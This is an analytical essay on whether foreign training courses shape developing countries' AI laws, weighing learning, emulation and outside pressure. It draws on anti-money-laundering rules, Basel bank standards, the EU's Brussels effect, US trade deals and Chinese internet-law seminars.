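Officials with few fixed opinions may be easier to persuade, but a later course can also change their minds. An official whom a British tutor can persuade is presumably also open to a Chinese lecturer's arguments, and Brazilian officials attended both British and Chinese courses in 2026. Unless she returns to colleagues who share her new view, she may adopt the last good argument she heard. Experiments with policymakers can show whether officials update their beliefs, but to affect policy, a new belief must also last until someone drafts the relevant clause.

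### Rules that nobody has tested

The main objection to the learning view is that officials may have little to learn from. Learning in the strict sense requires evidence about a rule's effects. Governments have decades of such evidence on tobacco taxes, but few AI rules have operated long enough to produce any.

The panel found more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, from laws to corporate codes, and concluded that they rarely include measures of real-world effectiveness. Some have no measurement tools, and others measure only inputs. Most of these instruments operate inside companies, but the panel also looked at national and international ones, and it listed the effectiveness of those among the questions on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions.

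An official can't learn whether a rule works from tutors who don't know. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that mandatory incident reporting reduces harm, and a tutor recommends it. If the tutor would recommend it 90 percent of the time when it works and 60 percent of the time when it doesn't, because it is standard practice either way, her estimate should rise only to 60 percent. If a study of actual results would be favourable 80 percent of the time when the rule works and 20 percent of the time when it doesn't, a favourable result should raise her estimate to 80 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a recommendation without results should move her only a little. If she comes home certain, something other than evidence probably persuaded her, such as the tutor's standing or the fact that Europe has the rule, and that would be emulation rather than learning.

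Defenders of the learning view can reply that officials can still learn a lot about risks, because there is much better evidence about what AI systems do than about what AI rules do. The panel reports that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". It also reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep databases of AI incidents that officials could search from their desks. An official who had assumed that a model tested in California was safe in Blantyre would have good reason to change her mind.

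Officials can also learn drafting methods. They can see without a trial that a reporting duty with no recipient will fail, or that two clauses define "developer" differently. Results from other fields also help. For example, the panel compares AI incident databases with established practice in other high-risk industries. Data protection law is a more closely related field, and it gives reason for caution. According to Okolo and Raji, critics have already asked whether EU-style rules suit countries with different economies and less capacity to enforce them.

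The reply works, but only for a narrower claim. The official may know that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in Chichewa, Malawi's most widely spoken language, and still not know whether to require testing, restrict what clinics can buy or issue a public warning. She can rule out the badly drafted options and the ones Malawi can't afford, but she has no results to help her choose among the rest. She may well pick the one that the tutor, the funder or a neighbouring country prefers.

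The panel calls this an evidence dilemma. Governments can act now on thin evidence, or wait for better evidence and perhaps act too late. The lack of tested rules is a reason to doubt that a course can teach Malawi's officials what to do, but given this dilemma, it isn't a reason for Malawi to do nothing.

### What training numbers leave out

In November 2026 the same panel published a brief on building AI capacity. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary on the UN Innovation Network's website, states that "training numbers tell only part of the story", and that the same is true of computing power and models. Whether a country benefits from AI also depends on its expertise, relevant data and effective institutions, and on its ability to evaluate and govern AI systems. However, the brief describes national training programmes as one way countries are building these capabilities.

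Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the panel also advised countries to choose technology based on the problem, the resources available and national priorities. That is close to Rose's advice about rules. A country that needs crop forecasts may be able to use a small, specialised system, and the panel argued that countries can avoid many AI risks by doing so. Officials from such a country might rightly conclude, after a week of training on general-purpose models, that it doesn't need one yet.

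The brief is mainly about benefiting from AI, so it is only indirect evidence about writing rules. The July report applies more directly. In it, the panel complained that standard measures of capacity count inputs such as investments, institutions and training programmes, and miss the deliberate development of human ability and the conditions that let people use it. China's promise of 5,000 places and Kenya's target of 20,000 trained officials are counts of this kind, since they measure how many people a government intends to teach.

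A defender of courses can accept all of this and claim only that training works where institutions can use it. That is more plausible, but the countries that the courses are meant to help often lack those institutions. At a briefing before the November summit on AI safety in Barbados, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). There are about 25 low-income countries, so most of them must have no team. An official from one of these could learn how to report incidents and return to a country with no team to receive the reports.

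### What learning would look like in the rules

If officials learn and apply what they learn, their countries' rules should differ from the foreign models in ways that fit local conditions. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy shows that such adaptation can be visible in a text. The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by how much risk they pose, from minimal to unacceptable, while the African strategy groups risks by type. According to Okolo and Raji, it covers environmental harm, system-level problems such as bias, structural problems such as unemployment, and threats to African values, including the loss of indigenous knowledge. They link the environmental category to Africa's experience of pollution from mining and oil. The strategy isn't binding, and because dozens of experts from across the continent contributed to it, it isn't evidence that short courses produce such adaptation.

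If this view is right, officials should also be able to give reasons for the rules they adopt. Minutes, consultation papers and explanatory notes should set out what a rule is supposed to do and why it would work locally, and preferably refer to something that came up on the course. Reasons are easy to add afterwards, so a note written before the ministry chose the clause is much stronger evidence than a preamble written after it. The reasons must also be specific, because any competent ministry compares options and considers costs, whether or not its officials trained abroad. Lodge and James (2003), in *The limitations of 'policy transfer' and 'lesson drawing' for public policy research*, doubted that lesson-drawing can be told apart from ordinary policymaking.

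If officials learn from training and apply what they learn, some of them should decide against the foreign rule. If officials from 30 countries study the EU AI Act and all 30 countries adopt its risk levels, it is hard to believe that each official compared the Act with conditions at home and found that it fit. Learning would be more likely to lead countries to different choices. A country with its own AI developers might adopt a testing requirement, while Malawi might drop it and keep incident reporting. A ministry that does nothing hasn't necessarily rejected the rule, so researchers would need a record showing that officials considered it and turned it down.

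Some providers might not welcome that result. LSE described its programmes as support for both stronger AI governance and "international regulatory alignment". Guterres planned to tell the Barbados summit that no single model can fit every country, according to Global Issues. If he is right, a good course should sometimes reduce alignment, and a funder who measures success by counting matching clauses would mistake the best students for failures.

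## The view that governments copy what looks proper

When a funder counts matching clauses, governments have a reason to write them. According to the emulation view, many governments would copy such clauses anyway to look respectable. The theory comes from sociology, and some of the best evidence for it comes from financial regulation.

### Why uncertain organisations grow alike

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become so similar. One reason they gave was coercion, meaning pressure from bodies that an organisation depends on. Another was shared professional training, which works much like socialization by giving staff in different organisations the same idea of good practice. Organisations also copy out of uncertainty. One that doesn't understand a technology, or has only a vague idea of its own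 goals, models itself on others that seem more legitimate or successful. DiMaggio and Powell stressed that this can happen without any evidence that the copied arrangement works better.

AI policy fits that description well. The lack of tested rules strengthens the case that officials copy rather than learn, because they can't find out which rule works but can still find out which rule the EU has.

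One of DiMaggio and Powell's examples is Japan, whose government sent officers abroad in the late nineteenth century to study the courts, army and police in France, the navy and postal system in Britain, and banking in the United States. The institutions Japan built on these models worked, so an institution copied from a respected model can still succeed.

In *Looking Like a State* (2013), the development scholars Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock argued that weak governments adopt the outward forms of governments that work, and that these forms then hide the missing functions. They called this isomorphic mimicry, a term taken partly from biology, where a harmless snake may be protected by having the same colouring as a venomous one. Donors approve of the new agency or law and keep providing money.

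This copying doesn't require anyone to be cynical, because outsiders can see whether an institution exists far more easily than whether it works. A visitor can check in an afternoon whether Malawi has an AI law, but would need months to learn whether anyone obeys it. An official who gets a law passed has something to show within a year, while one who spends three years teaching inspectors to read test reports may have nothing to show at all. The three scholars also described "premature load bearing", in which reformers give a new organisation more work than it can handle and it breaks down. A two-person regulator that receives 400 incident reports a year would be an example.

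Ranking systems can strengthen the incentive. Oxford University's Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model scores national institutions, and assessors have used it more than 120 times in over 85 countries. In *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth*, Albayaydh and Flechais (2026) argue that such scores help decide where donors send money, although they measure laws and agencies rather than how many people those reach. A country can score well on public awareness because it ran a campaign, even if few people understood it. They describe an imagined household in Amman, where Jordan's data protection law and cybersecurity strategy are in force. A domestic worker there doesn't know that the living-room camera streams to someone's phone, and she has nobody to complain to. They say newer indexes of AI governance work the same way.

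### What a course supplies

On this account, a course teaches officials what a respectable government is expected to have. At present that might be a national strategy, an ethics charter, a law that sorts AI systems by risk, and a regulatory sandbox. In a week in Geneva, the Malawian official would learn about several of these, and she would go home with her own sandbox plan and five-year roadmap. She would also learn to use terms such as "risk-based" and "trustworthy", which foreign readers take as signs that the ministry is up to date.

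The template also protects the official who adopts it. Jones and Zeitz (2019) note that bank regulators who follow international best practice are harder to blame after a crisis. Similarly, if a hospital chatbot harms a patient in Blantyre, an official can defend having used the European definition more easily than having written her own.

Emulation also changes the number of rules a course can be expected to produce. The earlier example gave each official a 50 percent chance of changing her belief about what the law should require, but an official who copies doesn't need to change it. Removing that step doubles the expected number of enacted rules from a course of 30, from 0.32 to 0.65. But if only one in ten copied rules is enforced, instead of one in two, the expected number of enforced rules falls from 0.16 to 0.065, or one for every 15 courses. These figures are invented, like the first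 set, but they show how emulation could increase the number of rules enacted after a course while reducing the number enforced.

### Anti-money-laundering rules

Money laundering is disguising criminal income as legitimate. In 1989 the G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to fight it, and FATF published 40 recommendations the next year. The standard policy package makes laundering a crime, requires banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, and creates an agency to receive the reports. This package is a reporting system, like the incident-reporting clause in the Malawian example.

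In *Power and Discourse in Policy Diffusion* (2008), the political scientist Jason Sharman asked why more than 170 countries had adopted this package in about two decades. He concentrated on developing states, many of which had little international finance to launder money through, and used qualitative evidence, including interviews and country histories. He found learning a poor explanation, because governments had little evidence that the policy reduced laundering, and the costs fell heavily on poor countries.

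Sharman found three other mechanisms. The first was direct coercion. In 2000 FATF began publishing a blacklist of uncooperative jurisdictions, which named 15 places at first and 23 in all. A listing could damage a country's reputation with foreign banks even if no government imposed a penalty. The second, which he called mimicry, was that governments adopted the rules because officials had come to see them as something a proper state has. The third was competition among financial centres, since none wanted investors to think it dirtier than its rivals. Sharman argued that power lay behind all three, because the rich countries in FATF had defined what "proper" meant.

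Sharman's later book, *The Money Laundry* (2011), more bluntly calls the policy "a symbol of what all modern, progressive states must have", as quoted in a review by WealthBriefing, a news service for wealth managers.

Sharman also tested the rules by posing as a customer and asking firms that set up companies to sell him an untraceable one, which the international standards forbid. Of the 45 firms that answered, 17 were willing to sell him one without proof of his identity, and 13 of those 17 were in the rich countries of the OECD. This result fits poorly with a simple version of the emulation view. If poor countries had adopted the rules only for show, their firms should have been the easiest to buy from, but they were often stricter than firms in Britain and the United States. A likely reason is that small financial centres faced inspection and the threat of a blacklist, while the most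 powerful countries had little to fear from either.

The case therefore mixes emulation and threat, and the threat has no close counterpart in AI, because no international body blacklists countries that lack an AI law. Jones and Zeitz treat FATF's standards as the only financial standards for which there is good evidence of states pressing other states to comply. International bank standards are a closer comparison with AI.

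### International bank standards

The Basel Committee, a group of regulators from the world's main financial centres, sets standards for how much capital banks must hold against losses. Under its first standard, Basel I (1988), a competent clerk could work out the required amount by hand. Under Basel II (2004), working it out for one large bank can take more than 200 million calculations. Basel III added more requirements after the financial crisis of 2007–8. The committee wrote these standards for large international banks, and nobody ran a concerted campaign to spread the two later versions beyond its members. The IMF and the World Bank advised countries with few bank supervisors to get the basic principles right first.

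Many poorer countries adopted parts of Basel II and III anyway, and Emily Jones of Oxford University led a four-year project to find out why. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (Jones, 2020) covers ten countries and one West African currency union. The researchers interviewed more than 200 regulators, bank employees and experts, and counted how many of 18 components of the two standards each place had put into its regulations. In 2015, three of the 11 places had adopted any. By January 2019, all but Ethiopia had adopted at least one.

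| Main driver | Places and components adopted, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Politicians seeking foreign capital | Pakistan 14, Rwanda 10, Ghana 8 |
| The IMF, working with a regional central bank | West African Economic and Monetary Union 10 |
| Regulators with strong links to foreign peers | Tanzania 8, Kenya 7, Bolivia 5 |
| Conflicting incentives, with rules adopted but not enforced | Nigeria 6, Angola 5, Vietnam 3 |
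| A government that directs credit itself, and so stayed out | Ethiopia 0 |

Jones found that concern about financial risk was rarely the main reason for adopting the standards. Rwanda's leaders wanted to make Kigali a financial hub. Angola's banks needed to keep their links to the global market, so the government adopted rules that would have ended its lending to political insiders, but did not enforce them. Partial adoption also seemed to improve regulators' reputations about as much as full adoption. The theory of isomorphic mimicry implies this result, since a distant investor sees only that the country "has Basel II".

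Bolivia's 2013 banking law shows how professional contacts can spread international rules. The country's left-wing government had little sympathy for market finance, but its regulators belonged to international networks of their peers and wrote a wide range of Basel rules into the draft. Politicians then added provisions for directing credit to the parts of the economy they favoured, so the final law combined two opposed ideas of what banks are for.

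Jones and Zeitz tested the effect of such networks statistically, using data on how many of Basel II's ten components each of 100 places outside the committee had adopted. They linked countries whose regulators belonged to the same international group of bank supervisors, across 12 such groups. In 2008, a country had adopted about 1.1 more components for each additional component its fellow members had adopted on average, after controlling for region, IMF agreements, trade links and the activities of banks abroad. A one-standard-deviation difference in peer adoption was associated with nearly one extra component, somewhat more than a one-standard-deviation difference in the size of the financial sector.

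By 2013 the link with peers was no longer statistically significant in the main model, although it was in alternative models. Competition for capital had become the clearer influence. By then the sample had shrunk from 96 countries to 65, because large emerging economies and EU members had dropped out.

Supervisors in these networks meet year after year to discuss how to apply the same standard, whereas a class in Geneva meets once. The community of practitioners that ITU hopes for would be closely comparable only if it kept meeting. Jones and Zeitz also could not separate learning from emulation, since a regulator who picks up a useful technique from a colleague and one who wants to keep up with colleagues would both adopt more of the Basel standards. Keen adopters may also seek out networks, so the selection problem applies here too.

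The evidence on training itself is thinner. The IMF and the World Bank train bank supervisors, and the IMF funds regional centres in East and West Africa that help them move to the newer standards. IMF encouragement mattered in the West African union. But Belize told surveyors that it had stayed out of Basel II on the IMF's advice, so IMF training didn't push every country in the same direction. According to *Key findings*, the Global Economic Governance Programme's summary of Jones's project, the IMF, the World Bank and global banks put less direct pressure on these countries than scholars had assumed. Regulators and politicians seem to have adopted the standards more because of how they wanted to appear to peers and investors.

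### Copying to save time

Defenders of copying reasonably reply that a small ministry would be foolish to write everything itself. Suppose Malawi has two officials working on AI, with about 440 working days a year between them. If researching and drafting an original clause takes 20 days and adapting a foreign one takes three, a 30-clause bill would take 600 days to write from scratch or 90 to adapt. The officials could use the time saved to visit the hospitals and banks that will have to obey the law.

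Using the same rules as other countries also has practical benefits. Jones and Zeitz report that Vietnam's regulators wanted Basel II partly as a common language with the home regulators of foreign banks. If Malawi used the EU's definition of a serious incident, a supplier could send Malawi's government the report it had already written for the EU. That would be a good reason to copy the definition even if a better one were possible.

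Jones also sets out the time-saving argument, but adds that a practice which works in one place may fail in another. Her case shows that the savings can disappear after a law is drafted, because the government must supervise compliance for as long as the law is in force, and a borrowed rule may need far more supervisors than it has.

A sensible government would therefore copy selectively, and bank regulators largely did. By 2015, countries outside the Basel Committee had adopted an average of 3.5 of Basel II's ten components, mostly the simpler ones. Countries with deeper financial sectors adopted more. The Philippine central bank changed the standard's treatment of loans to small businesses so that banks would keep making them. Concern for appearances may have persuaded governments to adopt some of the standard, while judgments about cost and fit influenced how much. Emulation and learning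 can both shape the same law, which makes it harder to count a country as evidence for one view or the other.

### Laws waiting for a user

A rule adopted for show also remains law, so people may use it later. A journalist can ask the minister why nobody has published the incident reports the law requires. A judge can apply a right to an explanation in a dispute over a loan, and a new minister can start enforcing a rule that her predecessor only announced.

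Tanzania is an example of the last. From 1991 it liberalised its financial sector under the influence of the IMF and the World Bank, but its supervisors' practice fell far short of its formal commitment to Basel standards. According to Jones, the central bank made implementation a priority only from 2009, after the appointment of a new governor with strong international connections. It then adapted the rules, for instance by setting different requirements for development banks. The earlier commitment had gone largely unimplemented for years, but the governor could build on it.

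Anti-money-laundering laws are a less encouraging example. *Corruption and Anti-Money-Laundering Systems* (Sharman and Chaikin, 2009) argues that these systems could be very effective against corruption because they give authorities access to much more financial information. A prosecutor could use a bank's report to trace a minister's bribe, for example. Yet the paper found that the systems were largely unused for this purpose, especially in developing countries, which had already paid most of the cost of setting them up. Having the systems did not give officials the will and freedom to use them.

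Andrews and his colleagues would add that a law passed for show can also do harm. Once it exists, donors move on and reformers lose their best argument, because the minister can reply that there is already a law. How much this matters depends partly on drafting. A court or journalist can later use a clause that specifies who must report, to whom and by when, but can do little with one that says developers "should promote safety". Spending an hour of training on that difference might do some good even in a ministry that wanted only the appearance of a law.

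### What copying would look like in the rules

If governments copy what looks proper, we would expect their AI rules to share headings, definitions and whole phrases, including some that make little sense locally. For example, a Malawian bill might refer to accredited testing bodies that Malawi doesn't have. Duties would be vague, because governments win approval by covering a topic, and precise duties provoke opposition. The laws would come without a budget, and enforcement would be weak unless outsiders inspected it, as they did in the small financial centres that Sharman studied.

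Each sign has other explanations. Learning and coercion can also produce similar wording, so even close similarity among national AI strategies wouldn't prove that governments copy what looks proper. Some governments draft vague laws on purpose and leave the detail to later regulations. A missing budget may mean only that the country is poor.

Records of what the ministry asked for could help with the last of these. A ministry that wanted to enforce its law would probably have asked the treasury for inspectors, even if the treasury refused, while one that wanted the law for its appearance would have had little reason to ask. A bill also looks more like emulation if ministers rush it out before a summit or an index review, after years in which local incidents prompted no action, than if it follows a scandal at a local bank.

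## The view that outside pressure and prior choice do the work

A third view holds that the course has no effect at all, not even showing a government that copies laws for appearance what a respectable law contains. On this view, by the time the Malawian official flies to Geneva for ITU training, her government has either decided to regulate AI or come under pressure from someone more powerful than her trainers. The course and the law come within a year of each other, but the law would have been the same without the course.

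One argument for this view is that trading partners can offer governments more than training programs can, since a program may offer only a certificate. *FACTBOX-Status of Asian Nations' Trade Talks with Trump* (Winarto, 2026) reported that in February 2026 the United States agreed to cut its tariffs on Indonesian goods from 32 to 19 percent in return for a long list of commitments. A minister weighing that offer is unlikely to choose which digital rules to keep based on what a mid-ranking official learned in a week abroad.

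The view combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others. Pressure from stronger states and large markets may decide which rules a government adopts or drops, and so may competition with rival countries. The third claim is that governments that already want rules are the ones that ask for courses, which can make a useless course look effective even without outside pressure.

### Governments that ask for the course

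If every course began like the Philippine Senate's, with AI bills already under consideration, laws would follow training everywhere, whatever the tutors taught.

An invented example shows how misleading it can be to compare countries that sent officials on a course with those that didn't. Of 100 governments, 40 want an AI law and 60 don't. An official goes on the course from 24 of the governments that want a law and 12 of those that don't. The course has no effect. Half of the governments that want a law pass one, and so does one in 20 of the rest. An evaluator would then find laws in 35 percent of the countries that sent someone (12.6 of 36) and 16 percent of those that didn't (10.4 of 64), and might conclude that the course had doubled the rate.

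Comparing governments that were equally willing to pass a law would correct the mistake, since half of the 40 willing governments pass one whether or not they send anyone. But the evaluator would have to know which governments were already willing before the course. Some signs of this are public, such as a tabled bill, a budget for a regulator or a minister's speech, but others are private, such as a president's promise to a lender.

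Training providers also choose which governments to work with. An organiser who wants results has good reason to go where a law is coming, as LSE and the British government did in Manila and Brasília. One who wants to help the neediest governments will go to ministries with no draft law and no staff, where few laws will follow and a useful course may appear to have had no effect. ITU's open circular falls between these approaches. It went to all member states, but someone in each ministry still had to care enough about AI to apply and find the airfare.

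Selection explains whether a country has an AI law better than it explains what the law contains. Philippine legislators had taken up AI bills before the LSE staff arrived, but a discussion of whether those bills fitted existing law could still have changed a definition or a deadline. A provider might consider selection good targeting, since a government that has decided to regulate has the most use for training.

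### The Brussels effect

The EU can spread its rules without threatening anyone. Its market is so large that few firms want to give it up, and for many products, making one version that satisfies the strictest regulator costs less than making several. A firm that already meets EU rules may then lobby its own government to adopt them, so that its rivals at home bear the same costs. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this process the Brussels effect. EU policymakers meant the AI Act to become a global blueprint in this way, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders*. Okolo and Raji, however, argue that the process compels poorer countries to conform.

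EU market pressure could lead to a Malawian AI law only if Malawian firms sold AI in Europe and could influence the minister, and there are probably few such firms. Governments had a more direct reason to copy the EU on data protection, because the EU restricts transfers of personal data to countries whose protection it considers inadequate. The AI Act has no comparable system for approving countries.

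Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, cite Joel Christoph's 2026 argument that the effect of EU rules outside the EU may also be weaker on AI firms. Firms that adapted to the EU's data protection law had to rebuild their systems for storing and processing personal data, after which keeping a weaker parallel system for other markets made no economic sense. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, with a full risk assessment for a hospital in Lyon and a minimal disclosure for one in Blantyre. This costs little because the expensive part, building the model, is already done.

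A single tier would also cost little, since the European documents already exist. A firm that withholds them probably worries more about revealing secrets or inviting questions than about the cost of sending a file. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, describes a compliance team that must choose between a package for Europe alone and one that regulators elsewhere can also interpret and accept. If developers choose the wider package, a Malawian clause asking foreign suppliers for copies of their European incident reports would give the ministry reports it could use.

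Iradukunda made an opposing argument in 2025, which Schwab and colleagues also summarise. Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet the Act's requirements. The code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and making a different model for each market would be costly, so the code becomes a worldwide baseline for the firms that sign it. Christoph partly allows for this by making an exception for the most capable general-purpose models, which the EU may eventually require developers to change.

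Both arguments can be right, because they concern different parts of the EU's rules. If a developer trains a model to refuse to help make a pathogen because the EU expects it, the model will also refuse in Blantyre, but the developer need not share its risk assessment outside Europe. Protection can still vary by country, because a developer can run a separate filter in one and leave it off in another, and even built-in safeguards are weaker in languages with little training data.

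Safety measures built into a model also don't add rules to any country's law. They give Malawi some protection without a rule, so its government has one less reason to write one. The Brussels effect could therefore make AI safer in recipient countries and still explain few of their AI safety rules.

The EU's own rules are also still evolving, according to *The EU AI Act* (2026) by the law firm Slaughter and May. The AI Act's enforcement framework took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission had earlier proposed delaying parts of the Act after technology companies objected, and the US commerce secretary had linked tariff relief to changes in digital regulation. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* recounts these events and concludes that public sources can't show how much the outside pressure mattered compared with real problems of implementation. The same difficulty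 arises in any country that softens a rule while negotiating over trade.

Governments can also draw on models from outside Europe. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* describes China's labelling rules for AI content and South Korea's AI law as distinct approaches, not additions to the European one. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, contrasts the idea of a global European standard with "experimentalist" governance, in which the AI Act is one approach among several and regulators cooperate more openly. Under experimentalist governance, a Malawian official studying the Act would be comparing options, and a course could help her do so.

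### What trade agreements ask for

Trade negotiators can name the rule they want, as American negotiators have long done with patents. Two recent US agreements show what they want on digital regulation. Malaysia signed one in October 2025 (The American Presidency Project, *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade*, 2025), and Indonesia signed the other in February 2026 (World Trade Institute, *Indonesia*, 2026). Neither agreement mentions AI in its main text, but several articles would limit what an AI law could do.

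| Subject | Malaysia | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|
| Measures that discriminate against US digital services | Must avoid them; a footnote preserves the right to regulate in the public interest | Must avoid them; the main text has no such footnote |
| New digital trade agreements that jeopardise essential US interests | Must consult the United States first | Must communicate with the United States first |
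| Access to source code and other proprietary knowledge | Can't demand it as a condition of doing business; exceptions include procurement, specific investigations, critical infrastructure and financial safety | Can't demand it as a condition of doing business; exceptions for procurement and specific investigations |
| US export controls | Must align with them | Must align with them |

A rule requiring companies to report serious incidents within 15 days would probably be compatible with both agreements if it applied equally to American, Chinese and local suppliers. A rule requiring testing before release would be harder to reconcile with them. A regulator could test a model through the same access that customers have, but demanding the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) before allowing a sale would probably breach the ban on requiring proprietary knowledge. Regulators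 may demand source code or an algorithm for a specific investigation or inspection, but it isn't clear that this exception covers weights.

Indonesia's annex goes further for medical devices, requiring Indonesia to accept a US Food and Drug Administration authorisation as sufficient evidence that an American-made device meets Indonesian requirements. Before authorising an American scanner that uses AI to read X-rays, for example, the Indonesian regulator could not ask for further proof that the system works on Indonesian patients. Accepting foreign test results can be sensible, but Indonesia would have promised to accept them whatever it thought of the tests.

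The annexes also affect existing rules. Malaysia agreed to drop a contribution requirement for US social media and cloud companies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Malaysia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade including cybersecurity*. It also agreed to repeal or permanently suspend a directive on routing internet address lookups through local servers. Ghifari (2026) reported in *RI upends domestic policies to get 19% tariffs in US trade deal* that Indonesia's deal affects rules including local content requirements and halal certification. On digital matters, nearly all of this pressure is for fewer obligations on American companies.

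The dispute over North America's trade pact is more directly about AI. The pact requires companies to disclose details of AI models only during government investigations, according to Reuters' *Warren accuses AI firms of trying to curb oversight in trade accord* (2026). A trade association that represents Google and Meta had told US trade officials that forced disclosure of source code, algorithms, weights and training data threatened the supply of AI services across borders. Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted the pact changed so that regulators could see key information without a formal investigation. So when LSE held workshops at the Mexican Senate in March 2026, the pact already limited the participants' choices on disclosure.

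These texts are better evidence of what the United States asks for than of what other countries must now do. Winarto reported that the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs behind the Indonesian deal a day after the signing, and that neither side had ratified the deal by late November 2026. But the tariff threat remained, because Washington had just announced new tariffs and US officials had told Indonesia that its rate would match the one in the deal. Governments also dispute what they have promised. Malay Mail's *‘Not mandatory, just consultation’* (2025) reported that, according to Malaysia's trade minister, the duty to consult about digital agreements didn't require Washington's approval.

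Washington can make precise demands when it wants a rule. The agreement gives Malaysia two years from its entry into force to ban imports made with forced labour. Yusof (2026) reported in *Why Malaysia’s 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* that Malaysia's lower tariff depended on its promised forced-labour reforms. On AI, American demands have concerned who gets advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reported that in December 2026 Malaysia accepted a US chip export rule for American firms but rejected limits on other countries' investors. None of these demands would lead Malaysia to require tests of a model's dangerous abilities.

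Rivalry between countries adds to the pressure, since a ten percent tariff helps Malaysian exporters most when their competitors pay more. Competition for capital helped spread strict bank standards, but investors in data centres may prefer light rules. *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch* (Juwita, 2026) reports that US technology companies were pressing Indonesia's government as two AI regulations neared completion. The drafts set broad principles and seek investment in talent and infrastructure.

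Competition of this kind would favour published strategies, which reassure investors, over costly duties. Schwab and colleagues mapped rules relevant to general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions that have influence but no developer of the most capable models, and found that only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. This fits the competition explanation, but concern for appearances would produce the same pattern, and most of the 20 jurisdictions are much richer than Malawi.

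### Chinese training and internet law

*The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism* (Shahbaz, 2018) is a report by Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political freedom. It contains the widely reported claim that Chinese officials had held trainings and seminars on new media or information management with representatives of 36 of the 65 countries that Freedom House assessed. On this account, China was building a network of countries that would follow its lead on internet policy.

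Some of the seminars lasted two or three weeks. In November 2017 China hosted one on "cyberspace management" for officials from countries in its Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The visitors toured a company whose products monitor negative public opinion in real time and help governments steer it.

The evidence about laws is strongest for Vietnam. Vietnamese officials attended a training in April 2017, and in 2018 the country introduced a cybersecurity law that, according to Shahbaz, closely mimics China's. The claim is weaker for Uganda and Tanzania, where restrictive cybercrime and media laws followed "increased activity by Chinese companies and officials" in Africa. The report does not tie either country's laws to a particular training. The World (2018) obscured this difference by reporting that discussions with Chinese officials had preceded new measures in all three countries.

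Shahbaz acknowledged that it isn't always clear what happens at the seminars. Freedom House had relied on Chinese state media articles and government press releases, according to The World. These sources are good evidence that a seminar took place but poor evidence of what participants learned or did afterwards.

The Vietnamese case still deserves some weight, because the training came before the law and covered a similar subject, and the law resembled the trainers' own. If Malawi passed a law that closely followed the EU AI Act after a week of training in Geneva, ITU would surely cite it as evidence of the training's influence.

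Vietnam and Tanzania could have adopted their internet restrictions without Chinese training. China's cybersecurity law was public, so Vietnamese drafters could read it on their own. China and Vietnam both have ruling communist parties that want to control political speech online. Vietnam had restricted what people could share on social media in a 2013 decree, four years before the training, and Tanzania had passed a cybercrime law in 2015. WTOP's *China Expands Its Surveillance Model By Training Other Governments* (2018) described governments as turning to Beijing for guidance, as we would expect if governments that already wanted such controls sought out the training. Chinese companies had also installed network equipment in at least 38 countries, so a government could have several kinds of contact with China at once.

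Restrictive laws were common that year. At least 17 countries approved or proposed laws restricting online media in the name of fighting false news, according to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2018* (2018). If attendance had nothing to do with these laws, and all 17 were among the 65 countries assessed, about nine of them (17 × 36 ÷ 65) would have sent officials to China by chance alone. A researcher could therefore find nine countries with both training and a restrictive law and still have no evidence that the training had an effect.

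The informative comparison is with the 29 countries that sent nobody. Suppose 15 of the 17 countries with restrictive laws had sent officials and two had not. Such laws would then have appeared in 42 percent of the countries that attended and 7 percent of the others. That would be a real association, but selection could produce it too, since a government planning to censor the internet has an obvious reason to visit China. Timing wouldn't rule out selection either, because a government that has decided on a law will usually train its officials before passing it. Elections are another possible cause, as Freedom House linked almost half of that year's declines in internet freedom to them.

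For Vietnam, a clause could be evidence that the seminar had an effect if it was missing from drafts written before April 2017, matched the seminar's materials more closely than it matched China's published law, and was proposed by an official who attended. As more countries pass AI laws, people will likely make similar claims about the AI workshops that China began in 2024, and those claims will need the same kind of evidence.

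### Rules that no strong state demands

Outside pressure can explain why a government adopts AI safety rules only if someone presses for them, and the United States, the most powerful state, has been pressing against them. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Donald Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" that would stifle AI, and added that "we won't allow that to happen", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reported the phrase as "globalist regulation". A government could read Anadolu's version as a warning against international control and IANS's as a warning against its own AI bill.

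American policy at home is less simple. In September 2026 Trump signed a short deal with technology leaders that relies on self-regulation, with internal controls on cyber, biological and chemical risks (AFP, *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*, 2026). In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called a separate, unpublished US framework a de facto licensing system for AI models and asked whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a foreign regulator might be unable to test an American model before release, whatever its own law required.

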